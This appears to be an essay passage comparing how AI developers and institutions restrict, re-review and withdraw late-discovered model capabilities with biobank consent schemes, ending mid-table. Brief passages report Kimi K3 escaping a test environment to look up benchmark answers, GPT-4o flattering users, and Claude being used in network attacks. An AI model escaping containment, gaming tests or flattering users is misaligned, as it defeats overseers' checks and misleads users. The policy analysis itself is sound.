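Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks its safeguards interrupted. The safeguards therefore did little to hinder ordinary scientists, at least on that test.

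But this arrangement restricts only abilities already identified as dangerous. If the model has an ability nobody suspects, Fable's users can use it too, and the safeguards will stop them only if their requests happen to look like risky cybersecurity or biology.

### Capability thresholds and stages of release

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply to a model. To set one, a developer or legislature names a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, chooses a test and a score, and decides which safeguards a model must have if it reaches that score. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to apply such rules by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds"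 unless safety and security improve to match.

Access to Mythos already depended partly on what it could do. When Anthropic first previewed these models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build adequate safeguards. Axios reports that in one test, Mythos wrote a program exploiting a known weakness in the core of Windows in 31 minutes.

The result of a threshold test depends heavily on the set-up. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed a 30% threshold with OpenAI's two settings on, but not with them off. Testers can allow for this by leaving a margin, but they can't set a threshold for an ability that nobody has identified.

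Staged release might help with unexpected abilities. A developer gives the model to a small group, watches what they do with it, and then expands access. If an unexpected ability turns up early, fewer people have access to it. But a small group is also less likely to find it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would come across an ability in a month. With 1,000 users, there is about a 1% chance that anyone finds it that month, whereas about ten people in a million would. The early users of Mythos were also mostly security specialists, who had no reason to ask it about letters between clinics.

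On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the last stage, general release, for new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and the delay may grow if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so neither measure affects abilities discovered in those models.

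In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also announced a new internal stage. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). The attack on HAWK took 60 hours, so two weeks is long enough for five searches of that length in a row. But Anthropic announced that attack more than three months after it launched Mythos Preview, so testers might well have missed it in the first two weeks.

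### Abilities that cross the tiers

The HAWK attack is hard to place in Anthropic's access system. Breaking a signature scheme is a cybersecurity matter, but the work is mostly mathematics, so someone could ask the model about the underlying problem without mentioning signatures. A filter trained to recognise cyberattacks might let that question through. None of the three access levels expressly mentions testing a proposed algorithm. Defense Access covers confirming weaknesses, and an independent researcher may report flaws in other people's products, so a cryptographer might qualify for that level. Yet a successful attack on a widely used algorithm could do more damage than most break-in tests that Anthropic allows only with certificates and background checks.

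Other work needs permission in two categories. For example, a security team might want to find out whether an attacker could make a DNA-printing machine ignore its list of banned sequences. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards could still stop the team. It would have to apply to the life sciences programme as well, even if its members know nothing about pathogens. The extra step may be sensible, since the combination is dangerous. But if each reviewer assesses only one half of the project, they may both overlook what someone could do with the two halves together.

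Like the donor's form, Anthropic's categories leave out reasons. A rule about "exploit development" names an activity but not the rule's purpose, which is presumably to stop people from attacking others. Another of the programme's conditions is closer to that purpose, as it requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This condition would also apply to a method of attack that nobody has invented yet, because it concerns who might suffer the damage. It doesn't work for HAWK, though, since no single person has authority over an algorithm that anyone may use.

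### Tiers at the hospital

None of these tiers would have restricted the dementia flags. Looking for signs of dementia in a letter is neither a cyberattack nor dangerous biology, so a company's safeguards would probably let any customer do it, and the hospital's board would have needed its own tiers.

Suppose in January it had divided the model's uses by subject, into correspondence, staff rotas and diagnosis, and allowed only the first two. The EU's list of high-risk uses also names areas of use. The doctor asked a follow-up question about a letter, which she might honestly have regarded as correspondence. The answer concerned diagnosis, but she could not have known that until she read it.

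Tiers by user and by stage would have worked better. The board could have let all staff summarise letters, let doctors ask other questions about their own patients, and let a small research group test new uses on old letters with the names removed. The rules would then have allowed the doctor's first question if the patient was hers. The research group would have run the trial on sixty letters, and would not have known the names of the three patients who had never been assessed. The board could have written these rules without foreseeing that the model might detect dementia.

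A tiered scheme would still have needed a rule for moving a use from one tier to the next. Without one, every doctor in the hospital could have started asking about dementia the following week, before anyone knew how often the model's flags were wrong. The board might, for example, require staff to tell the research group when the model suggests an illness nobody has raised, and not to repeat the question with other patients. A doctor would still be free to act on her own reading of a letter.

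Tiers for patients would have run into the cloning problem. Suppose the hospital had asked patients whether software could use their letters for administration, diagnosis or research. A woman with a heart condition says yes to diagnosis, thinking the software might find something about her heart. In September it flags her for dementia, which she would have preferred not to know about. The hospital could have also asked about findings on other illnesses, because a clinician can foresee that a search may turn up something unexpected without knowing what.

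### Who the tiers leave out

Mikkelsen and colleagues object to tiered consent on grounds of fairness, because whoever draws up the categories decides which differences matter and will probably choose those that matter to most people. A donor from a minority with strong beliefs about what may be done with dead bodies might find no option on the form that reflects those beliefs, while other donors find the choice they want.

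Wiertz and Boldt reply that a form can also offer the option of being asked about every study, which would accommodate any set of values. But this brings back the work that tiers were meant to save, mainly for donors with unusual views. Wiertz and Boldt also suggest letting the public help choose the categories. That would satisfy more people, though a majority could still overlook a small group.

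People left out of an AI permission scheme may also lose protection. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity because they decide who gets the strongest tools. A self-taught tester in a country with unreliable business records may find it much harder to prove her credentials than a bank with a large security department, even if she is just as honest and her clients face the same attackers. In June, the government allowed only selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, so defenders elsewhere could not get it however well qualified they were.

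The companies can reply that open access would help attackers too, and that careful selection protects people who never get access. If an approved researcher finds a weakness in common software and its maker fixes it, everyone who installs the fix benefits. Smaller applicants are also eligible under Anthropic's rules. Individual researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can apply for Defense Access, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with two certified testers, a year-old registration and evidence of recent work. People who only want to check their own code for mistakes don't need special access.

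This is a good reason to have some restrictions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic draws them in the right places. Fixes to common software do little for a hospital that runs an old program nobody else uses, so its security staff may need the model themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whom it approves. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't mention any outside appeal in its rules. It could publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects, by country and organisation size, which would help outsiders judge whether the scheme is fair without showing attackers how to pass the checks.

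## Asking again when something new is found

If a biobank's consent form mentions cancer but not cloning, the biobank can guess what a donor would have said about cloning, or it can ask her. Asking used to be slow and expensive, because staff had to trace people who had moved, post them a form and wait for it to come back. Two proposals from the 2010s, dynamic consent and meta-consent, use websites and phone apps to make asking cheaper. Asking again is easier for a hospital that discovers a new ability in its software, because it can call a meeting of its board. But the hospital still has to know when to ask again, who should answer, and what staff may do in the meantime.

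### Setting the terms online

In *Dynamic consent: a patient interface for twenty-first century research networks*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) describe a personal web page that links each participant to the researchers. Depending on which options the biobank decides to offer, she can give broad consent, ask the researchers to approach her about every study, or set different rules for different kinds of research. She can also take a break, for example if her illness gets worse. Software attaches her choices to her data and samples.

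RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, was one of the first to use the model. When Teare, Hogg and colleagues (2017) described it in *The RUDY study*, a participant went through these steps:

1. She registered on the website and read the information sheet and consent form.
2. A member of the team phoned to answer her questions, and she agreed aloud and then returned a signed form.
3. The team confirmed her diagnosis with her doctor and opened a private profile for her.
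4. In her profile she ticked which parts of the study she would join, who could use her data, and how often she wanted to hear from the team.
5. When the researchers added something new, they emailed her, and the new option stayed at "no" until she changed it.

She could change her answers at any time. According to *The RUDY study platform*, the team would then stop supplying the affected samples and data to researchers but would not destroy them. Anything the team had already made anonymous was unaffected.

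With meta-consent, people first choose how they want to be asked for consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested it with a phone app in Denmark. The app explained how researchers might use people's health records, and then four possible answers: never, ask me every time, broad consent and always. Users picked one answer for each type of data and each type of research. The app then showed them roughly how many requests to expect and how far their choices would restrict research. In a full system, people could change their answers at any time and would get regular reminders to review them.

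Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 adults, and 221 completed the app. Half of them finished in under four and a half minutes. Their answers differed a good deal by type of research:

| Type of research | Never | Ask every time | Broad consent | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private, commercial | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Private, non-commercial | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
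| Danish | 1.8% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 38.0% |
| International | 3.2% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |

Very few people wanted to shut companies out altogether, but most wanted companies to ask. A form offering only yes or no would have hidden this. Nearly nine in ten also thought it important that citizens have such a choice. However, the app only collected preferences and no requests followed, so the 137 people who wanted to hear about every commercial study never found out what that would be like.

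### What participants do with their choices

CHRIS, a health study in a rural valley in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent the longest, since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people enrolled by 2018 and that only 22 of them, about one in 600, changed any of their choices in that time. The most common change was about whether to be told of medical findings. Half of the changes came within about 18 days of the original consent, so many were probably second thoughts rather than responses to new research or a change in someone's life.

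Such a low figure could mean that people were content or that they had forgotten about the website. Almost everyone had originally agreed to share data, which suggests contentment. In a 2014 survey of some participants, people also said they valued being able to change their minds. But people can value that option without making the effort to use it.

Australian Genomics, a national research programme, has better evidence of people losing touch. It built a web application called CTRL (design described in Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021). Haas, Madelli and colleagues (*Evaluation of CTRL*, 2023) offered it to 579 people in a study of inherited heart conditions, and 91 registered. Of the 86 whose visits the researchers could track, 67 logged in only once. Nobody changed an answer in more than two years.

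However, 58 of the 91 had asked for a message every time researchers received their data for a new project. When the programme began sharing data, it emailed 50 of them, and five got a second email. None logged back in, either to change their permissions or to stop the emails. They may have read the message and been satisfied, since they had asked to be told about new projects, not to approve them. The programme can't distinguish people who read the message from people who never opened it.

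RUDY's participants seem more active, perhaps because people with rare diseases have few other ways to advance research on their conditions. By January 2017, its 566 participants had completed 5,461 questionnaires, and *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* gives 2,708 registered patients by April 2020. The technology can also save time. When the team wanted to recruit participants' healthy relatives for comparison, it finished asking for new consent within two weeks, which Teare and colleagues estimate could have taken about six months by post.

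When researchers considered adding dynamic consent to EXCEED, a study of more than 10,000 people in and around Leicester, they consulted participants first. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (Wallace and Miola, 2021) reports that people in four small discussion groups trusted the researchers and were happy with things as they were, although Wallace and Miola had expected enthusiasm for the change. Participants did like the idea of updating their address online or choosing how far to withdraw, and some could no longer say what they had agreed to. They generally felt that the study should contact them no more than two or three times a year. They belonged to the study's own engagement group, so other participants would probably want even less contact.

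A 2026 review of biobanking guidelines, *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, finds that most uses of dynamic consent are still pilots. In the evidence so far, many people want control but few exercise it after the first visit, except in small groups with a strong interest in the research.

### A hundred million requests

Suppose a biobank with 500,000 participants supports 200 studies a year and asks everyone about each one. It would send 100 million requests a year, or nearly four a week to each participant. Someone who answered every request, at a minute each, would spend three hours and 20 minutes a year on them. That is bearable, though the interruptions would probably bother her more than the time. If only one participant in six responded, roughly the share who signed up for CTRL, each study would have about 83,000 participants, and they might not be typical of all participants.

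Meta-consent would reduce the number of requests. If 150 of the studies were public and 50 commercial, and donors answered as the Danes did, the biobank would send about 38 million requests to donors who want to be asked every time. A donor who wanted to hear only about commercial studies would get about one request a week, still far more than EXCEED's participants had in mind.

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) raise this burden as one of their objections in *Broad versus dynamic consent in biobank research*. The Ethics Blog (2013), run by research ethicists at Uppsala University, put it more sharply in a post about their article, which said that researchers could come and go while donors served "a life-long commission as ethical gate-keepers". Ploug and Holm call it routinisation when tired participants start clicking "yes" without reading. Consent given out of habit doesn't protect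 participants, because they haven't considered whether the study could harm them or conflict with their values.

Steinsbekk and colleagues also worry that dynamic consent shifts ethical review onto individual donors. An ethics committee can examine a study's methods and compare it with other studies, which a donor reading a summary on her phone can't do. If the committee assumes that donors will refuse bad studies, it may also check less carefully. They add that frequent personal contact may encourage the "therapeutic misconception", in which people believe that research is meant to treat them when its purpose is to produce knowledge.

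Kaye and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that dynamic consent doesn't replace broad consent, because a participant can give broad consent through the website and choose to hear nothing more. Mascalzoni and colleagues argue similarly that it doesn't replace ethics review. CHRIS participants choose within rules set by the study and its overseers, and some answers, such as agreeing to storage in the biobank, are conditions of taking part. In RUDY, a committee that includes patients must also approve each application for data. An ethics committee keeps its full role if it reviews every study before donors hear about it.

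The reply about fatigue is less satisfying than it looks, because CHRIS has avoided fatigue largely by not asking about every study. Participants agree to broad areas of research, such as heart disease, and to detailed rules about access and sharing. In *Dynamic consent: a royal road to research consent?*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) argue that dynamic consent is a distinct kind of consent only if it means asking about each study, and is otherwise a useful tool for managing broad consent. This matters because Kaye and colleagues also claim that broad consent can't be meaningfully informed. If they are right, a website shouldn't offer broad consent, even to a tired donor who wants it. If donors may choose it, it must be good enough for them, as Ploug and Holm accept.

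### Telling donors without asking them

Bruns and Winkler also distinguish informing donors about a study from asking them to approve it. A biobank can tell donors about every use of their samples and leave their broad consent in force unless they object. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call "dynamic broad consent". Patients would give broad consent once, and an app would then regularly tell them about finished and planned studies. They could withdraw from one study or from all of them. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* describes a version in which every new use prompts an email with an opt-out link, though its authors knew of nobody who had tried it.

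Under dynamic broad consent, a participant who ignores the message stays in the new study, whereas RUDY would leave her out. The biobank keeps nearly all its samples this way, but it relies on her having seen the message. The 50 Australians who didn't log back in show how uncertain that is. A biobank could use both rules, though somebody would have to decide which studies donors would not expect. Silence would then count as a "yes" to another study of the same kind and as a "no" to something unexpected, such as cloning or a new commercial partner.

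Barnes and colleagues propose using generative AI to make the information easier to follow. In their "demonstrated consent", a donor first gives broad consent to certain fields of research. The biobank then links her sample to a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared record whose past entries are hard to alter. Each planned or completed use of the sample adds information to the token. A chatbot with access to the record answers her questions, in simpler language or with analogies if she prefers. She can change or withdraw her consent, but she does not have to do anything.

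In a critical reply in the same journal, *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) point out that a chatbot can state falsehoods, and that nobody has said how many errors are acceptable when someone is deciding about her own body. European law gives people a right to have data about them erased, which is hard to honour in a record designed to be permanent. If donors see the blockchain only through the chatbot, they can't check it themselves, so an ordinary database might do as well. Alexiou and colleagues also ask whether a donor's broad consent simply continues if she never talks to the chatbot, or whether she must review it now and then.

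*Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* (Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) raises a legal difficulty. If the chatbot adapts its explanation to each person, 500,000 donors may read 500,000 different descriptions of what they are agreeing to. One donor might have read an analogy that left out drug companies. A biobank could reduce the problem by giving everyone the same short legal text, using the chatbot only for questions, and keeping a copy of each conversation.

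A better explanation also won't help people who don't want to spend time on consent. In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) showed seven heart patients a one-page consent form and a longer one with more choices. In interviews, most preferred the longer form, but they also wanted consent to take less effort and were happy to use shortcuts for doctors and researchers they trusted. They wanted to be told at the start of the form if AI would process their data. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but their answers fit the pattern in the larger schemes.

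### When an institution has to decide again

An institution that has authorised an AI system can renew its decision more easily than half a million donors can renew theirs, because it has a secretary, a calendar and people whose job is to answer. But if a hospital runs 40 AI systems and each changes once a month, a board that reviews every change has 480 decisions a year. Within months its members may tire and approve changes mechanically, as donors do when they are asked too often. The board therefore needs triggers, which are events agreed in advance that require it to review a system again.

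A capability threshold is the most precise trigger, but it works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. A new elicitation method can also be a trigger, even when the model is unchanged. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would have been a good reason to repeat other tests of the same model. People publish new prompting techniques constantly, so an institution could ignore those that make little difference on a standard set of tasks and reopen its decision only for the rest.

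New tools are easier to spot, because somebody has to connect them. Larger computing budgets and higher usage limits are also easier to spot if the provider tells its customers about them. An incident is the hardest trigger to ignore, but it comes latest, and someone may already have been hurt. Institutions can learn earlier by counting near misses and paying attention to incidents elsewhere.

None of these triggers would have alerted the invented hospital in September. The model had crossed no set threshold, and nobody had come to harm. The doctor had only asked a follow-up question, with no special method or new tool. The hospital needed another trigger, a report from staff that the system had done something nobody anticipated when its use was authorised.

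Someone then has to judge whether the old permission covers the finding, as reviewers do when they check a new study against a biobank's consent form. The person who wants the new use is badly placed to judge this alone. The doctor who found the dementia flags understands them best, but she may be excited about them. An outsider is more independent but may need weeks to understand what the system does.

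The institution also has to say what people may do while they wait for a decision. It usually makes most sense to let the approved uses continue and hold back only the new one, except for controlled tests. Allowing the new use in the meantime would favour whoever starts first, while stopping the whole system would punish staff for reporting. If the finding makes an approved use look dangerous, that may justify stopping the approved use too.

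### Rules that already require another look

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the large-scale risks acceptable. The report must also describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A good permission should include similar conditions, so that everyone knows in advance what would reopen the decision.

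The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's reasoning. The code's examples include most of the triggers above: further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and better methods of testing. For its most capable models, the developer must generally also send an update every six months.

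Under the code, a developer that is changing its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers something about a model already on the market, such as a new capability, it must finish the assessment within a reasonable time, and the model can stay available until then. This weaker rule is understandable, since a developer can delay an update, but millions of people are already using the released model. The developer makes the first judgement, and the updated report goes to the AI Office, not to customers such as the hospital. The code concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so the dementia flags would be unlikely to trigger a new assessment.

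Developers' own safety frameworks have also tied retesting to the calendar. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to reassess a model fully once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for a new round of tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. With regular dates, nobody needs to notice a particular discovery for retesting to happen. A three-month deadline counted from the launch of Claude Mythos Preview would have fallen shortly before Anthropic announced the attack on HAWK, and a six-month deadline after it, but neither would have ensured that testers tried HAWK.

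OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 relies more on events. The company must reassess a model if it changes access to the model so much that its earlier report no longer applies, for example by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. In all three companies, staff and executives decide whether the condition is met. They can also rewrite the frameworks, so they could remove a trigger they find inconvenient.

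Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) suggest a more systematic method in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants, usually before operation begins. In a dynamic safety case, developers link each claim to measurements they keep collecting. Suppose one claim is that a model can't help a beginner break into a company's network, and the evidence is that it fails 95% of a set of hacking tasks. If a new tool cuts the failure rate to 70%, software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful, and the people responsible have to review them.

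This would show a board which part of the argument had failed, so it would not have to reread the whole argument each time. But the software can only monitor the measurements someone has chosen. The hospital might have tracked how often summaries left out a dose, and that figure would not have changed when the model flagged dementia.

Meta-consent lets a donor decide in advance which studies need a new request. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for updates to medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

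For example, the maker of a program that detects dementia in brain scans might plan to retrain it every year with scans from more hospitals, and promise to release a new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. The FDA would not need to review each version. If doctors then found that the program could also detect small strokes, the plan would not cover that use, because changes made under it must keep the device within its intended use. A predetermined plan handles foreseen improvements well and leaves the regulator more time for unforeseen ones, but the manufacturer must still submit the unforeseen ones for review.

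The newest arrangement may provide a more independent judge. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

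An auditor could check whether a company acted when its own triggers were met, and whether it had reasonable grounds for deciding that a finding changed nothing. How well this works will depend largely on the auditing standards. An auditor who visits once a year may learn of a discovery eleven months late, and an auditor whom the company hires and can replace has a reason to report favourably. An auditor's report that a company followed its procedures also does not authorise a new use.

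### A trigger rule for the hospital

Suppose the hospital's board had adopted the following rule in January, when it authorised the model to summarise letters:

> If the model suggests something about a patient's health that nobody treating the patient has raised, staff report it by the end of the next working day and do not repeat the question with other patients. Two reviewers, one of them from outside the department, decide within five working days whether the existing permission covers this use. Approved uses continue in the meantime. Only the research group may test the new use, and only on letters with the names removed. The new use remains forbidden unless the board approves it within eight weeks.

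In September the doctor asks her follow-up question, sees the model's answer and reports it the next day. She didn't need to know beforehand that she was leaving the approved purpose, because the rule depends on the answer, not the question. The reviewers' decision is easy because the board approved only summaries. Other staff keep summarising letters. The research group runs the trial and then extends it to several thousand letters, so the board has an error rate to consider when it meets.

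The last sentence of the rule copies RUDY's setting for new options. If the board is too busy to decide, doctors can't treat its silence as approval. A careless or overworked board could block a useful test by not deciding, but the research group would have good reason to remind it.

The research group works without names, so nobody knows who the three flagged patients who have never been assessed are. If the flags are right, the rule makes these patients wait at least eight weeks longer than they might have. The board could reasonably accept that delay for an illness that develops over years, but not for signs of a stroke, for which it should let the reviewers shorten the deadlines. The board could also have someone outside the research group keep the key that links letters to patients, so that the hospital could find these three if the flags proved reliable.

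Staff will sometimes report trivial findings. If 300 doctors each report two surprises a year, the reviewers will have 600 reports to read. Many will be about the same few abilities, so the reviewers can group them and send the board perhaps a dozen questions. Unreported surprises will be harder to handle. A doctor who has seen the model mention memory problems twenty times may no longer think of this as new, and a new locum may assume that the board has already approved it.

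## Withdrawing permission once a capability is found

If the hospital's board decides that the dementia flags do more harm than good, it can tell doctors to stop asking for them. That prevents further use, but the two doctors who ran the trial still have the three names. Similarly, a biobank donor who changes her mind can stop future research on her samples but can't undo what researchers have already done with them.

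### What a donor can take back

In its 2009 leaflet, UK Biobank offered participants three levels of withdrawal:

- **No further contact:** UK Biobank stops contacting the participant, but it keeps using her samples and information and goes on collecting new information from her health records.
- **No further access:** It also stops collecting from her records, but researchers can still use what it already has.
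- **No further use:** Researchers can no longer use anything of hers, and UK Biobank destroys her samples.

The middle level of withdrawal would suit someone who joined a biobank at 25 and, by 45, dislikes what has been added to her medical records. Researchers would see no new entries in her records but could still use the blood she had given.

Even "no further use" has exceptions. UK Biobank warned in the leaflet that it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out, that it would hold her information for audit, and that it couldn't remove her data from finished analyses. The current summary on its website omits these exceptions. *How can I leave the programme?*, from the newer British biobank Our Future Health, mentions similar ones.

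Suppose researchers publish the average blood pressure of 400,000 participants and one participant then withdraws. Removing her reading would barely change the average, and other researchers may already have used the published figure. Leaving it in does her little harm, since nobody can learn her blood pressure from the average. Keeping a copy of the individual records is more serious, because somebody could use her entry in a new study.

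Many such copies exist. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) counts about 1,500 institutions that could download participants' data, with names removed, before the rules changed in August 2024. The institutions had to delete the data when their projects ended, but about 700 have not confirmed that they did. UK Biobank can demand confirmation and send auditors, but it can't search every computer.

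Withdrawal works better on the platform where most researchers now have to use the data. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, from April 2026 researchers lose access to files that include a withdrawn participant's data until they accept an updated version. But the data that appeared for sale that month came from this platform. UK Biobank believes that people altered participants' records and then exported them, which was possible because nobody checked the files researchers exported as results.

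Few UK Biobank participants withdraw. About 2,000 of the half a million have left completely since recruitment, and another 10,000 have asked for no further contact. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 people about the sale listings, and by 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, most at the "no further use" level. Participants may have stayed because they still trust UK Biobank. Some may also have realised that leaving would not delete copies other people already had.

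### Restricting a model after release

A company that hosts an AI model can restrict its use at any time. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of "deployment correction", and companies have used all of them in some form:

| Response | What the developer does | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Bans some users, or serves only approved ones | In 2025 Anthropic banned accounts after a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations |
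| Limit frequency | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | In February 2023 Microsoft limited people to 50 questions a day to its Bing chatbot, which had behaved strangely in long conversations |
| Restrict features | Filters answers, shortens the model's memory or tries to remove an ability | In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, after it had produced historically inaccurate ones |
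| Restrict use cases | Forbids some applications or limits the model's tools | In June 2020 Amazon stopped police forces from using its face recognition service |
| Shut down | Takes the model off the market, switches it off or deletes it | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days |

Most of these companies were dealing with bad behaviour or a controversial use. Anthropic's case is the closest to a late-discovered capability, since the attackers got Claude to do most of the work of breaking into networks by itself. Amazon's case is the most useful model for the hospital, because other customers could keep using the same service. A provider could likewise forbid dementia flags and still allow the summaries.

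Developers can also combine these five measures. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, a company raises its hourly limit, which allows a political group to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old limit for almost everyone but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and improving its monitoring, it lifts the limit again.

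OpenAI used a milder form of shutdown in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI rolled back to the previous version within days. It later said its pre-release tests had not measured this behaviour, although some testers had felt that something was slightly off. A rollback works only if an earlier version is free of the problem. The hospital's model could flag dementia from the day it was released, so the provider would have no version without that capability to restore.

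Restricting a feature can also block permitted uses and miss prohibited ones. Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 letters a day, of which 30 discuss a patient's known dementia. A filter that blocks any request mentioning dementia would stop those 30 letters from being summarised, but it would let through a doctor's question about whether a patient "seems forgetful". A filter based on the doctor's likely intention would do better, but it would sometimes misclassify requests.

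### The cost to people who rely on a system

Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and Galactica before many people had come to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more reluctant to withdraw a model once customers have built it into their own products, and they expect this problem to grow. The problem is worst when an ability is discovered late, because users have had longer to arrange their work around the model. By September, the invented hospital has been using its model for eight months. If the model summarises 300 letters a day and each summary saves a doctor five minutes, switching it off would add 25 hours to the doctors' combined daily work.

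Users objected strongly when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had become attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

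OpenAI was replacing an old product, so it could give in to users' objections without putting anyone in danger. If it had found that GPT-4o could help people break into hospitals' computers, those objections would have carried less weight, because most of the people at risk would not have been users. Users' dependence on a model can also be part of the reason to withdraw it. Some of what people missed in GPT-4o may have been its readiness to agree with them, which OpenAI had been trying to reduce since April.

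UK Biobank suspended access to its platform for safety reasons in April 2026, although almost all the researchers who lost access had done nothing wrong. The suspension stopped analyses already running, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conferences and funded projects. According to UK Biobank, most understood the need for it but lost patience because nobody could tell them when it would end. They had first heard that the platform would probably reopen in early May. It was still closed in June, and UK Biobank had decided to keep it closed until it could check the files that researchers take out.

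Withdrawing permission is easier and less disruptive if the provider has prepared customers to carry on working without it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers state in contracts that they may restrict a model, so that customers expect it, and arrange a fallback, such as a weaker model or human staff. The hospital could also make sure that its doctors still have time to read letters themselves if they need to.

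### Weights that nobody can recall

All five corrections depend on the developer controlling access, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer can't ban a user, lower a limit or switch anything off, even if someone uses the model in a way the licence forbids.

An institution that runs an open-weight model can still withdraw its own permission to use it. A hospital, for example, could delete its copy or stop staff from asking the model about dementia. Neither the hospital nor the developer could control the copies at other hospitals.

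Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how soon after release withdrawing permission can matter. Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that it planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could change the version it hosted, but not the copies that people had downloaded.

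Open models also limit what a closed developer achieves by withdrawing an ability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes an AISI finding that two recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if Anthropic completely blocked a hacking technique in its own models, attackers might have to wait only about half a year for an open model that could perform it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which people use a leaked model to invent ways around the filters on a stronger hosted model, and its developer has to withdraw it because the filters can't be fixed fast enough.

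### What Moonshot removed in advance

A developer that can't withdraw an ability later can try to leave it out. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It made the model available on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as its training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises it used later in training. For the open release it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three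 attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin gives Moonshot's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
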